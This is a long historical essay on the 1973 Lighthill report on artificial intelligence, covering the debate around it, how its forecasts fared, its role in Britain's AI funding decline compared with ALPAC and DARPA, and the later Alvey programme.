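One recent success didn't fit Lighthill's assessment. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written a program that held a conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It followed instructions to stack them, questioned instructions that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done earlier. Some researchers who had shared Lighthill's pessimism told him that the program had revived their faith in AI as a single field.

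Lighthill added a postscript about Winograd's thesis. He praised it warmly and accepted that the program was a robot in his sense and a success. But he argued that even with a large computer and very sophisticated programming, the program could only just hold a slow conversation about a table of blocks. Winograd's methods depended on detailed knowledge of that little world, and Lighthill expected them to meet the combinatorial explosion in a much wider one. He concluded that the program's main contribution was to the psychology of language, in category C.

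Sutherland objected that Winograd's program was not an isolated event, because it used languages and techniques that other researchers in category B had developed over ten years. Lam sided with Lighthill, and by 1990 he saw no evidence that robotics had been able to use Winograd's work or that anyone could apply the technique to the wider world. As a forecast about this method, Lighthill's postscript was one of the best parts of the report.

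Lighthill's classification was also flawed. He defined category B as work that was neither useful nor about the nervous system. When work in B succeeded, he could move it to C if it shed light on human language, or to A if it proved useful. He expected the better robots to move to A or C in the same way over the next 25 years. Under those rules, almost only failures would remain in B. Sutherland came close to saying this when he complained that the vague definition and the lack of names might have led Lighthill to credit B's achievements to C.

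### The televised debate

A televised debate followed. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution*, a web page from an Edinburgh AI institute, dates it to June 1973 and lists the speakers as Lighthill, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. The chemist George Porter chaired it. According to the programme description, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, Lighthill was very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the very largest computers. This claim was stronger and simpler than the one he had made in print, where he declined to speculate beyond the end of the century.

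McCarthy's computer files include an *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), dated 22 June. It answers the complaint that AI researchers wasted their time on games and toy blocks with a question: "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" Geneticists use fruit flies because they are small and breed quickly, and the outline credits the Soviet computer scientist Kronrod with calling chess the fruit fly of AI. It also questions calling the field a failure after 25 years, when making machines as intelligent as people may take a long time. The notes include a suggestion to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI.

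The outline also lists the public's legitimate complaints, including that too many experimenters were satisfied with making a computer do something new, without trying to learn anything general from it. McCarthy repeated this complaint in his 1974 review, where he called it the "look ma, no hands" disease and judged AI only moderately successful so far. He and Lighthill were fairly close in their views of what the field had achieved, but they disagreed about whether the thing it was trying to achieve existed.

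### Scoring the forecasts

Lighthill limited his forecasts to the next 25 years, saying that speculation beyond 2000 was too uncertain to base any decision on. He gave no time frame for several of his best-known remarks, including those on handwriting and speech. He also quoted some hopes from letters that "able and respected scientists" had sent him in 1972. He did not name the writers, who described possibilities rather than making firm predictions.

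| Claim in 1972 | By about 2000 | In 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lighthill:** the best chess programs play like county club players, and masters beat them easily | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | The best programs beat every human player | Right in 1972 |
| **Lighthill:** reading handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Postal machines read many handwritten addresses | Ordinary phones read handwriting | Right for about fifteen years |
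| **Lighthill:** speech recognition works only for very small vocabularies | Shops sold software for dictating ordinary sentences | Phones transcribe conversation in many languages | Right until about 1990 |
| **Lighthill:** poor prospects for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable | Firms and the European Commission used them, with human editing | Free general translation is available to anyone online | Wrong by 1990 |
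| **Lighthill:** purely logical theorem provers lose to the combinatorial explosion | A general prover settled the Robbins problem, open since the 1930s, in 1996 | AI systems prove research problems that mathematicians had left open | Mostly right to the mid-1990s |
| **Lighthill:** the 1970s are too early for teaching programs that generate their own material in ordinary language | Still experimental | Chatbots do this routinely | Right |
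| **Lighthill:** no general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century | None | Large language models learn from text and work across most subjects | Right |
| **Lighthill:** AI splits up within 25 years | Speech, vision and robotics had their own conferences, but AI departments survived | One method, the neural network, dominates all of them | Partly right by 1997, wrong since |
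| **Enthusiasts:** an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge, possibly in the 1980s | The largest expert systems held some 30,000 rules on one subject | Language models come close to the description | Wrong by decades |
| **Enthusiasts:** machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence by 2000 | No, outside chess and calculation | Machines lead in many tasks and trail in others | Wrong on the date |

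Lighthill did clearly better than his correspondents on predictions with dates. He deserves somewhat less credit than the table suggests, because he reported the forecast about general learning systems as the general conclusion of students of the subject. His most successful prediction was close to the common opinion of 1972, and his opponents in print didn't really contradict it. Sutherland said nobody could know, and McCarthy said he did not see how to set a date.

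McCarthy did make a firm prediction about chess, betting £250 that programs would be well above amateur standard by 1978. He lost when David Levy, a Scottish chess master whom Lighthill had thanked in his acknowledgements, beat the strongest program that year. McCarthy also expected master-level play to require programs that recognised patterns and "chess ideas", but machines reached that level mainly by searching much deeper and faster. Deep Blue still scored positions with a formula that people had designed, much as Lighthill had described computer chess. Twenty years later, a program called AlphaZero learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, with no human-designed formula.

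Lighthill's clearest error was about machine translation. By 1990 the European Commission was using the Systran system to translate its official documents. People still had to edit the output, which once rendered "satellite channel" as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English Channel. But the system was good enough to be worth buying, and Lighthill's claim was about commercial value.

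Lam concluded that Lighthill was probably more right than wrong. Lam's judgement holds up for the first 17 years, but he was counting applications in use, which was Lighthill's preferred test, and basic research nearly always looks bad by that test. Michie thought that Lam had repeated Lighthill's mistake of classifying a subject from a distance, and had left out most of its recent advances.

### Right for 1972, wrong as limits

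Handwriting, speech and translation have the same history. Lighthill accurately described what programs could not do, but the reason he gave made the failure seem more permanent than it was.

Lighthill's reason was that learning ran into the combinatorial explosion. He thought a machine might learn to recognise words from examples, but only with a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits. This would be true if learning meant searching through combinations, but a modern neural network learns without listing the possibilities. Training starts with arbitrary numerical settings, measures the error in the network's answers, and adjusts every setting slightly to reduce it, many millions of times. This takes huge amounts of data and computing power that nobody had in 1972, so Lighthill could not have seen it working, but the explosion was never the barrier to learning that he thought it was.

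Lighthill was surprisingly polite about neural networks. He put them in category C, as theories of how the brain might recall, classify and generalise, and thought the more speculative theorists had a real role there. He expected the benefits to go mainly to psychology. By 1990, however, Lam had noticed that computer scientists were using simplified networks to match patterns, while psychologists had little hope of simulating real ones. An idea from the study of the brain had moved into automation, which was the kind of exchange Lighthill had found missing between the two fields. It eventually transformed most of category A.

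Lighthill made no definite claims about the 21st century in his report, so chatbots are mostly evidence against what was said in the television programme. He came nearest to naming a permanent limit when he wrote that software might be unable to simulate the nervous system's powers of self-organisation. Programs that learn languages from examples are evidence against this, though they are poor simulations of a nervous system.

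McCarthy's 1974 review has held up better on AI's long-term prospects than anything in the 1973 volume. He complained that people periodically announced a general scheme for intelligence, published predictions based on it, and turned out to be mistaken. He wrote that such schemes would continue to appear and that one would most likely prove adequate eventually. He asked only that their inventors express their hopes more cautiously.

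### Did the forecast about category B fulfil itself?

Lighthill predicted that category B would go on failing, lose prestige, and then lose funding. His forecast was worldwide, but he was writing for the council that funded most of the British work, and he remarked that its decisions could have a very substantial influence on the field's future in Britain.

Lam rejected the idea that the report's predictions were self-fulfilling, because AI research was under way all over the world and a British committee could not have stopped it. This seems right for the technical forecasts, since American researchers had far more money than British ones and still had no general learning system by 2000.

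Lighthill's forecast about funding remains unsettled. Michie replied that Britain had produced a substantial share of the world's best AI work in 1973, that funding then collapsed, and that the most gifted people were the most likely to emigrate. He also denied that category B had withered elsewhere, writing that in 1990 new centres combining computing with psychology, linguistics and brain science were opening almost every day. If category B kept its support elsewhere and lost it only in Britain, where Lighthill was advising the funder, his advice is a more likely cause of the British decline than any weakness in the research.

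Michie was hardly a neutral witness, and he defined category B broadly, as everything in the overlap between computation and cognition. His main example of the bridge at work was Edinburgh's robot, which he said owed much to psychologists. He singled out Gregory, crediting him with the maxim that the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself. Agar thinks the maxim probably came from a 1968 memo by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who was quoting a view held at the Stanford Research Institute. It may therefore have reached Edinburgh from other robot builders.

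Lighthill was trying to bring about part of what he predicted. In his 1986 interview, he described his role as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists.

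## Did the Lighthill report cause Britain's AI winter?

The Lighthill report was only partly responsible for Britain's AI winter. It helped to end robot research at Edinburgh, and for about ten years it gave British committees an easy reason to reject work labelled AI. But the SRC kept funding some AI throughout, the Edinburgh group was already breaking up before Lighthill visited it, and there is almost no evidence that American agencies cut any funding because of the report.

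### The usual story

Accounts differ on how much damage the report did. Some say it brought British AI research to a virtual halt. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that it formed the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI in all but two universities. They add that oral tradition gives a more colourful account, involving political ambitions and personal animosities. Alan Bundy, who had come to Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, goes furthest. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he blames the report for a drastic reduction in AI funding across the world.

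Russell and Norvig wrongly attribute the decision to the government. Ministers left the choice of research to the SRC, and there is no sign that any of them ordered AI grants to stop. The SRC didn't stop them either. In July 1979, a junior education minister told the Commons that the council regularly assessed its support for AI and had recently begun a review of the work relevant to robotics (Hansard, 1979). The phrase "all but two universities" also suggests a bigger change than there was, because Edinburgh and Sussex were the two main centres both before and after the report.

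Lighthill had not asked for any of this. He named no sum of money, no grant to cancel and no university to drop. In his text, printed in Lighthill and colleagues, he came closest to an instruction when he wrote that if AI consisted only of advanced automation (category A) and computer models of the nervous system (category C), the two overlapped so little that they should be treated completely separately in research support and in university departments. Since he thought the bridge between them (category B) had mostly failed, a reader on a grants committee could conclude that AI should not be funded as a single field.

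### How an opinion became a cut

While Lighthill was finishing his survey, the SRC's published policy was to increase funding for machine intelligence, as set out in its 1972 review of computing science. Michie stressed this in 1990, and said that Flowers had commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis, that the survey then circulated informally among government departments, and that nobody ever referred it to the SRC's full council for a decision. On paper, then, the council remained committed to expanding the field Lighthill had attacked.

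Michie dates the end of the FREDDY robot project to February 1973, two months before the SRC published the Lighthill report and four months before the television debate. Any effect the report had on the project came when only officials and a few scientists had read it. The public dispute came too late to affect the decision to end the project, though accounts of the episode tend to give the dispute most of the space.

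Michie's procedural point is probably correct, but it doesn't show much. Council members had discussed a draft at their Swansea weekend in September 1972. A funding body can abandon a policy without voting to reverse it, by declining applications one at a time.

Martin Lam, a former civil servant, gives the most convincing account of how that happens. He had sat on a Research Requirements Board, one of the committees that advised the government on which research to fund, and was called for jury service during the same period. The members of both groups were honest and well-meaning, but when someone put a proposition to them they fell silent, because most of them didn't know what to think. Then one juror would say "That policeman was a liar", and the others would gratefully form a view around it. Lam thought Lighthill had played that juror's role for British science, and that his report led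 committees to lean against AI when they would otherwise have kept wavering and making somewhat random decisions.

If Lam is right, the report could do more damage than its contents justified because, as he says, its effect was strongest on the great majority who had not read it. They knew only that a very eminent man was against AI, and would not have known that Lighthill approved of two of his three categories. It also follows that the report could sway only people who were already unsure. A council that believed in the work would have ignored Lighthill, and Michie names at least one member who did disagree, Eric Eastwood, chief scientist of the General Electric Company.

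American researchers tried to change the SRC's mind. Agar's footnotes record a letter to Flowers from Nils Nilsson, with ten other signatures from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California, and a separate letter from Charles Rosen of SRI, dated 1 June 1973. In December a correspondent named Rutovitz wrote to an Edwards, presumably Sam Edwards, who had succeeded Flowers as chairman. He offered the Mars "crawler" that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California was planning as a practical example of category B. None of this brought the robot project back. Rutovitz argued on Lighthill's terms by looking for a customer who needed a robot, whereas Stuart Sutherland had defended research on intelligence in general. Anyone applying to the SRC in the following years would have felt the same pressure to call their work engineering or psychology.

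### Edinburgh after 1973

The damage was worst at Edinburgh, and most of what is known about it comes from Jim Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007). Howe was describing his own institution, where he took over Richard Gregory's group in 1970 and ran the later department for nearly twenty years.

The university had already reorganised AI once. When Gregory resigned in 1970, it turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee and made each of the three research groups a department. Bernard Meltzer's Department of Computational Logic, which worked on automated reasoning, joined them as a fourth. The school was presumably meant to let people who couldn't share a department work alongside each other, but the tension between the senior staff continued.

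The University Court, Edinburgh's governing body, appointed a committee under Norman Feather to review AI. After consulting inside and outside the university, the committee reported in 1974 that Edinburgh should keep AI research but scrap the school. The university replaced the school with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Meltzer. Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, outside the department that had grown from his own group. Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex, leaving none of the three men who had shared the founding grant in the department.

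The new department did well with what it had. David Warren's version of Prolog, a programming language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project in the 1980s. Bundy worked on programs that controlled their search for solutions to mathematical problems by reasoning about their own methods. Howe built computer-based learning environments for schoolchildren. The department also began teaching undergraduates in 1974–75, which its predecessors had never done. This gave the university a reason to keep the department that didn't depend on the SRC.

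The Prolog work also complicates the story. Warren's best-known Prolog system, finished in about 1977, ran on a DEC-10, the computer that Edinburgh had been pressing for when Flowers commissioned the survey. The researchers evidently got to use one within a few years of the report that supposedly ended their work.

Edinburgh lost its work on general-purpose robotics and many of its researchers. By 1973, after years of work on vision, touch and planning, its second FREDDY robot could assemble objects from a heap of parts. According to Michie, most of the researchers who lost their jobs found places overseas. Harry Barrow, whom Michie thought central to the robot's success, went to SRI in California. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, stayed in Britain and moved to Imperial College London in 1975.

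Geoffrey Hinton's case doesn't fit the usual story as well. He took his doctorate at Edinburgh under Longuet-Higgins, working on neural networks, and left for California in the late 1970s after finding it hard to get support in Britain. Neural networks were in category C, which Lighthill had praised. One career proves very little, but Hinton's is what we would expect if, as Lam argues, committees remembered that the report was against AI but forgot which parts it criticized.

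### What the figures can show

Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year series of British AI grants that runs through 1973, so estimates of how far funding fell rely more on testimony than on grant figures. One reason is that the SRC paid for AI out of its computing budget, so AI had no separate total. Lighthill's categories must have made AI spending even harder to add up, since a vision project might go to one committee as automation or to another as psychology. Michie relied on James Fleck's 1982 study for the report's effects, and he took from it a history of people dispersing, with no table of grants.

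The few figures for Edinburgh before and after the report aren't comparable, because the earlier one counts publications and the later ones count academic posts. Michie listed nearly 80 papers, books and postgraduate theses that his department alone, which was funded largely by grants, produced between 1968 and 1973. Howe says that the Department of Artificial Intelligence had an academic staff of 4 when the Alvey programme began in 1983, and that this rose to 15 as the department took advantage of the new money.

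Four was still very few for a department that covered automated reasoning, cognitive modelling and children's learning, taught undergraduates, and was the main successor to what had been one of the leading AI centres in the world. Some of the shrinkage had nothing to do with funders. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, who worked on the theory of computation, left in 1979 to join the university's computer scientists. But AI had not expanded at Edinburgh, although the SRC had meant to expand the subject in 1972.

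### Would it have happened anyway?

In November 1982 Lighthill told John Kingman, then chairman of the council, that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", and suggested that Kingman check this with the university's Principal, John Burnett. He noted that Michie had accepted the university's offer of early retirement that year.

This is partly true. The reorganisation ended a quarrel that had consumed the senior staff for years, and the new department did good work. But the new review of British AI that Kingman had sent him, by Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so he was not a partisan of Michie's. If he thought the staff and facilities needed that much improvement, the department can't have been flourishing in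 the sense that mattered to the people working there.

Lighthill's claim raises the question of how much the university would have done without the report. Gregory had left before anyone commissioned it. The school had failed, and the university, which had already rearranged its AI groups in 1970, would very likely have done so again. Howe also reverses the usual order of causes, saying that the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard how badly the senior staff were getting on. If so, the quarrel led to both the report and the reorganisation, and people blame the report for some of the quarrel's effects.

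By 1975 the SRC was also planning for almost no growth in its budget, and prices in Britain rose by about a quarter that year. Funding for a costly robot in a divided department was therefore at risk whoever wrote the report.

These causes explain the loss of FREDDY and Michie's isolation quite well, but they are much worse at explaining why the winter lasted so long and reached people who had no part in the quarrels, such as those at Sussex. Howe, who had every reason to know about the infighting, still thought the report had provoked a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted a decade. Lighthill is most to blame for this lasting effect, because budgets recover and quarrels end when people leave, but committees went on citing, or half-remembering, the report.

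### ALPAC

The United States had been through something similar with machine translation after the ALPAC report of 1966, although the American committee worked in almost the opposite way to Lighthill.

The committee had seven members, two of whom, David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation. They looked at whether the government needed more translation and found that the supply of translators exceeded the demand. They also looked at cost. When the Georgetown University project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

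The committee also measured translation quality. John Carroll, a psychologist and one of its members, took passages from a Russian book about machines and thought and collected six English versions of each, three by human translators and three by computers. Two groups of eighteen people, only one of which could read Russian, rated how intelligible each sentence was. They then read the original, or a careful English translation of it if they couldn't read Russian, and rated how much new information it gave them. A high score on this second measure meant a bad translation, because a good one would have left them nothing to learn from the original. The human translations scored clearly better on both measures.

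ALPAC's recommendations were specific as well. Besides funding for computational linguistics, the committee recommended work on faster human translation, better reference books for translators, and ways of judging translation quality and cost. The Lighthill report told British roboticists that they had chosen the wrong subject but gave them no comparable guidance.

Michie contrasted the Lighthill and ALPAC reports in 1990. He said that ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, and his colleagues were recognised for their knowledge of the technical area, so linguists and computer scientists could be confident that they had not reached their decision lightly, whether or not it was right. He complained that the custom in Britain was to ask an expert in some other field.

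This seems fair as a comment on how to run a review, but it overstates how much the method affected the result. Machine translation researchers still resented ALPAC, and American funding for their subject stayed low for even longer than British funding for AI. In both cases, sponsors were already losing confidence, an authoritative report expressed their doubts, and the report remained influential after circumstances had changed. Carroll's experiment made ALPAC's criticism much better founded, but it doesn't seem to have made the consequences milder or easier to reverse when the technology improved.

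### Did Lighthill influence DARPA?

Bundy's claim that funding fell across the world depends mainly on the United States, which did most of the world's AI research. The chief sponsor there was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). In the 1960s the agency supported a few laboratories generously, without competitive review or firm promises of results, but it became stricter in the mid-1970s. Some people have linked this change to the Lighthill report because of the timing, and American researchers certainly knew about the report. Nilsson and his colleagues had protested against it, John McCarthy had debated its author on television, and the journal *Science* ran an article on the affair in July 1973.

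American rules on military research funding had begun to change before Lighthill started reading about AI. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. The restriction was named after Senator Mike Mansfield. The historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, points to a further law of 1973 that applied specifically to ARPA. Members of Congress were concerned that the military was gaining too much power over universities, not with technical problems in AI such as the combinatorial explosion. The law affected far more than AI.

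The histories of individual American projects also count against Lighthill's influence. The best-known American robot of the time was SRI's Shakey, which moved around rooms and planned its own route past obstacles. ARPA funded it from 1966 until the project ended in 1972, before the SRC published his report. The agency also went on funding robotics at Stanford. *Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Programming, and Network Protocols* (Earnest 1974), a report to ARPA on the work it sponsored there between July 1973 and July 1974, lists robotics among the accomplishments, alongside theorem proving and natural language understanding. Robotics was roughly Lighthill's category B, so ARPA was still funding such work in the year after he declared it a failure.

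The cut that people cite most often is in speech recognition. In 1971 ARPA started a five-year programme to build systems that could understand sentences from a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976, but the agency declined to pay for the next stage. Lighthill's report had called large expenditure on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", but the programme still ran for its full term after the report. It ended under George Heilmeier, who had become director in 1975 and was asking every project exactly what it was for and who would use it. Heilmeier was an electronics engineer who had helped to invent the liquid-crystal display, and he had little need of Lighthill's report to prompt those questions.

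No letter or minute has come to light in which an ARPA official cited Lighthill as a reason for cutting AI funding. Such a document would settle the question. Officials who wanted to cut AI may have found his name useful in conversation, but that influence would have made very little difference to the budget. Haigh says only that it remains unclear how, "and indeed whether", the attack on one British laboratory set off an international collapse.

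In the same few years, British and American funders both became less patient with AI researchers who had promised too much, and the Americans did so without anything like the Lighthill report. British funding would therefore probably have tightened somewhat without the report. American researchers could absorb the tightening better because they had several large laboratories and more than one agency to apply to, while Britain had two main centres that depended heavily on a single council.

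### Was there a first AI winter at all?

Many accounts describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter and name the Lighthill report as its main cause. Haigh thinks this winter never happened. He suspects that historians have paid too much attention to a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, and that counting ordinary researchers, students and papers would show something closer to steady growth.

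He first looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when the SRC published Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 23 per cent a year over that period, compared with roughly 19 per cent a year in the four years before 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's rise did not just reflect the growth of computing. By 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

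Haigh also searched Google's digitised books and found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common throughout the 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, a period usually called a golden age. Nearly a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and two years later AI researchers in the United States founded a national association. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the real winter followed the government-funded boom in expert systems in the 1980s and lasted two decades.

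The book counts are weaker evidence than the membership figures, because books attacking AI use the phrase as often as books praising it, and several well-known attacks came out in these years. Members paid for their subscriptions, and people don't usually join a group in such numbers when they think its subject is finished.

The best reply to Haigh is that he measured interest, while people who remember a winter are mostly talking about money. A newsletter subscription cost a few dollars, but research on vision or robots in 1975 needed a large computer and a team of programmers, which only a handful of sponsors could pay for. A field can therefore gain thousands of readers while its best-equipped laboratories lose staff. Haigh partly concedes this, writing that perhaps the people at the "highly visible sites" were suffering, but he doesn't give the agency-by-agency budgets needed to settle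 the matter. Still, a winter is usually defined as a fall in both funding and confidence, and his figures make it very hard to believe that confidence fell among American computer scientists in general.

His figures are less informative about Britain because SIGART was a largely American group. The British AI community survived, and its society held conferences at Sussex in 1974 and at Edinburgh in 1976. But British scientists who approved grants and appointments seem to have lost confidence in a way that their American counterparts did not. Howe, a good witness on this point, thought that the loss in the United States was smaller. Galanos (2023) wants historians to move beyond dividing AI's history into winters and summers, and the British case supports him to some extent. In the years that people call a winter, Edinburgh lost its robot and most of its senior staff, but it also started teaching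 undergraduates and produced one of the most influential programming languages in the history of AI.

Haigh also writes that the SRC commissioned the Lighthill report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. Agar found a preliminary steer in the letters but nothing so definite. If Haigh is right, the report can't have caused the cut at Edinburgh, because the SRC had already decided on it and wanted a distinguished scientist's name to support it. The report's influence would then lie almost entirely in the ten years when committees with no grudge against Michie took it as a verdict on everyone else in the field, which Flowers probably never planned.

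## Why did the Alvey committee recommend investment ten years after Lighthill?

Ministers asked the Alvey committee what British computer and electronics companies needed to compete with Japan, not whether Lighthill had been right. The committee, chaired by John Alvey of British Telecom, chose AI as one of four technologies worth backing and gave it about 7 per cent of the money, under a different name. Official opinion of AI had improved since 1973, but the field benefited mainly from a programme that people outside it wanted for other reasons.

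### Two groups looking for money

In September 1981 the Engineering Board of the SERC, as the SRC had become that year, cut funding for microelectronics research by a quarter in its annual five-year plan. The board's independent members thought microelectronics had done well enough over the previous five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired the council's Information Engineering Committee, tried and failed to reverse the cut. The council eventually agreed that his committee could have more money if the Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which advised on dividing up the science budget, would provide it. To persuade that board, Clarke needed to propose a national initiative, not just request a larger grant.

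The European Commission and twelve large electronics companies, including GEC, Plessey and the computer maker ICL, were already planning a joint research programme called ESPRIT. Clarke and David Thomas, of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, began work on a British equivalent.

AI researchers were lobbying the same committee. Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski wanted a special programme in what became known as intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), software that reasons from a large store of facts and rules. They put their case to Clarke at Imperial College in August 1981, before the microelectronics cut and two months before the British visit to Tokyo.

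Ministers were also interested by then. In July 1981 Margaret Thatcher, now prime minister, announced a panel of advisers on information technology and a small Cabinet Office team for the subject (Hansard, 1981).

### Tokyo and Abingdon

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry held a conference in Tokyo to announce a ten-year project, starting in 1982, to build a "fifth generation" of computers. *Introduction to the fifth generation* lists the project alongside Japanese national projects in supercomputing and robotics. The new machines would work on many parts of a problem at once, accept spoken input, and use AI.

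The Department of Industry sent six observers: its own Reay Atkinson, Charles Read of the Inter-Bank Research Organisation, Alan Fox of a Ministry of Defence laboratory, and the computer scientists Brian Randell, Mike Rogers and Roger Needham. They returned convinced that the Japanese were serious about creating an entirely new kind of computing.

Part of the Japanese plan rested on logic programming, which Kowalski and the Edinburgh group had helped to found. John Garrett, an opposition spokesman on industry, later told the Commons that, according to the Alvey report, Japanese interest in British research had alerted the government (Hansard). Japan's interest probably did more for AI's reputation than any argument its supporters could have made. Committees had heard for years that the field had failed, and now they learned that a foreign trade ministry was building a national project on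 some of its results.

In November Clarke wrote to Atkinson suggesting a workshop to plan a national programme. Atkinson admitted that his department could not organise one, and Brian Oakley, the SERC's secretary, quickly offered to host it. Clarke chaired the workshop, which met in Abingdon for four days from 4 January 1982. All six members of the Tokyo party came, and most of the others worked for universities, the research council or government departments.

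The workshop proposed spending £250 million over five years, on top of existing budgets, "directed at a single focus, Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems" (IKBS). The government would pay the full cost of long-range research. AI had never had such official standing in Britain, although most of the money would go elsewhere. The plan gave £60 million to IKBS research and demonstrations, and £110 million to chips and the tools for designing them. The workshop hoped that the goal of building knowledge-based machines would determine which chips and software were worth developing.

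Companies heard the plan at the end of January, at a meeting opened by Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, with no journalists present. They recommended a committee of inquiry. Executives from GEC and Ferranti told a senior civil servant that John Alvey should chair it. They knew Alvey from the Ministry of Defence, where he had placed contracts with their firms. Baker knew him only slightly but accepted the suggestion.

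### Who sat on the committee

The committee had twelve members. Six came from British Telecom, GEC, Plessey, ICL, the chipmaker Inmos and the software firm Logica. Read represented the banks' research organisation, and four were officials from the Department of Industry, the Ministry of Defence and the SERC.

That left one academic, Needham. The committee invited him only after its first meeting in April 1982, when somebody pointed out that the universities would do much of the research but had no representative. One member thought the omission reflected a feeling that "the wrong sort of people" had written the Abingdon plan. In July a junior minister, John Butcher, told the Commons that the committee was made up of senior industrialists and academics (Hansard, 1982).

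The first meeting was also bad-tempered. An industrialist asked the Ministry of Defence's representative what he was doing there. The ministry had been planning its own chip programme, which would have paid companies' research costs in full, but had agreed to merge it into the new one, where companies could expect less generous terms.

Alvey wanted to begin with the market. *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler, 1990), a review of a history by Oakley and the journalist Kenneth Owen, quotes Alvey as saying that he argued for about an hour for something like a business case, then gave up and agreed to talk about technologies. The committee adopted four: advanced chips, software engineering, the human-machine interface (how people and computers communicate) and IKBS.

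The Alvey committee received substantial evidence from 115 organisations, fifty of them universities, polytechnics and their computer centres. Participants later said that the programme would have been much the same without this evidence. The industrialist responsible for the chip section refused to start from scratch and edited the draft that European companies had prepared for ESPRIT. The committee's report contained no cost-benefit analysis, although the earlier ALPAC report had examined need and cost.

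### How AI's share fell

The committee reported in September 1982 and proposed spending £352 million, usually rounded to £350 million, over five years. The table compares this budget with the one from Abingdon.

| Area | Abingdon, January 1982 (£m) | Alvey, September 1982 (£m) | Share of Alvey total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 65 | 90 | 26% |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 20% |
| Demonstrators | 30 | 58 | 16% |
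| Human-machine interface | 5 | 44 | 13% |
| IKBS | 30 | 26 | 7% |
| Computer-aided design of chips | 45 | 25 | 7% |
| Education | – | 20 | 6% |
| Communications | 8 | 19 | 5% |
| Distributed computing, management and other items | 37 | – | – |
| **Total** | **250** | **352** | **100%** |

IKBS and chip design were the only two of these research areas whose funding fell, while the total rose by £102 million. The demonstrators planned at Abingdon were to be IKBS systems, but the Alvey committee wanted large projects that would draw on all four technologies. Counting the demonstrators, AI's share fell from 24 per cent to 7 per cent.

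One of the Abingdon party blamed the chip companies, which he thought had "crept into" the committee more than they should. The figures only partly support him. Chips and chip design together fell from 44 per cent of the budget to 33 per cent, while software engineering and the human-machine interface rose from 14 per cent to 32 per cent. Philip Hughes of Logica led the members who wanted more for software and systems, and Derek Roberts of GEC led those who wanted more for hardware. They never settled the argument, and both sides got more money in the budget. AI had no such advocate. Its only academic on the committee was Needham, who in 1973 had doubted that there were many general principles of intelligence to find.

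The 7 per cent understates AI's share by Lighthill's definition, which included speech recognition and computer vision. Oakley's history puts some work on speech and images under the human-machine interface instead. The £26 million was also a lot for British AI. After inflation, it was between seven and eight times the £1 million that Stuart Sutherland had thought too much to spend at once in 1973, though it covered five years.

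### Why "intelligent knowledge-based systems"?

In *To every thing there is a season*, Georghiou (2018) gives the usual explanation of the name IKBS, which he calls possibly one of the most obviously committee-designed terms ever coined. He writes that by 1981 leading AI academics were ready to rehabilitate their subject, and that they invented the term to avoid both the stigma of the Lighthill report and the looser label "expert systems".

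Georghiou is a good witness, since he spent seven years on the official evaluation of the Alvey programme and knew many of the people involved. The motive is also plausible, because if Martin Lam was right that most committee members remembered only that an eminent man had been against AI, a proposal for IKBS would not have reminded them of it. But Georghiou was writing more than thirty years later, and no known document from 1981 records this motive.

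The name also did little to hide that the work was AI. The SERC's own review of the field in 1982 was openly about AI, and Edinburgh kept its Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Earl of Bessborough named Edinburgh's "artificial intelligence department" as a partner in one of the programme's first large projects when he described them to the Lords (Hansard (1984)). Similar terms were common abroad. The Japanese planners described their machines as knowledge information processing systems, and Americans had been calling expert systems "knowledge-based" for some years.

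Avoiding Lighthill was therefore probably one motive among several. The new name also described a narrower subject than the old one. Researchers who asked for money for knowledge-based systems were asking for it in the area where Lighthill had conceded that AI worked. They had, in effect, accepted part of his criticism, whether or not they would have put it that way. (Michie certainly would not have.)

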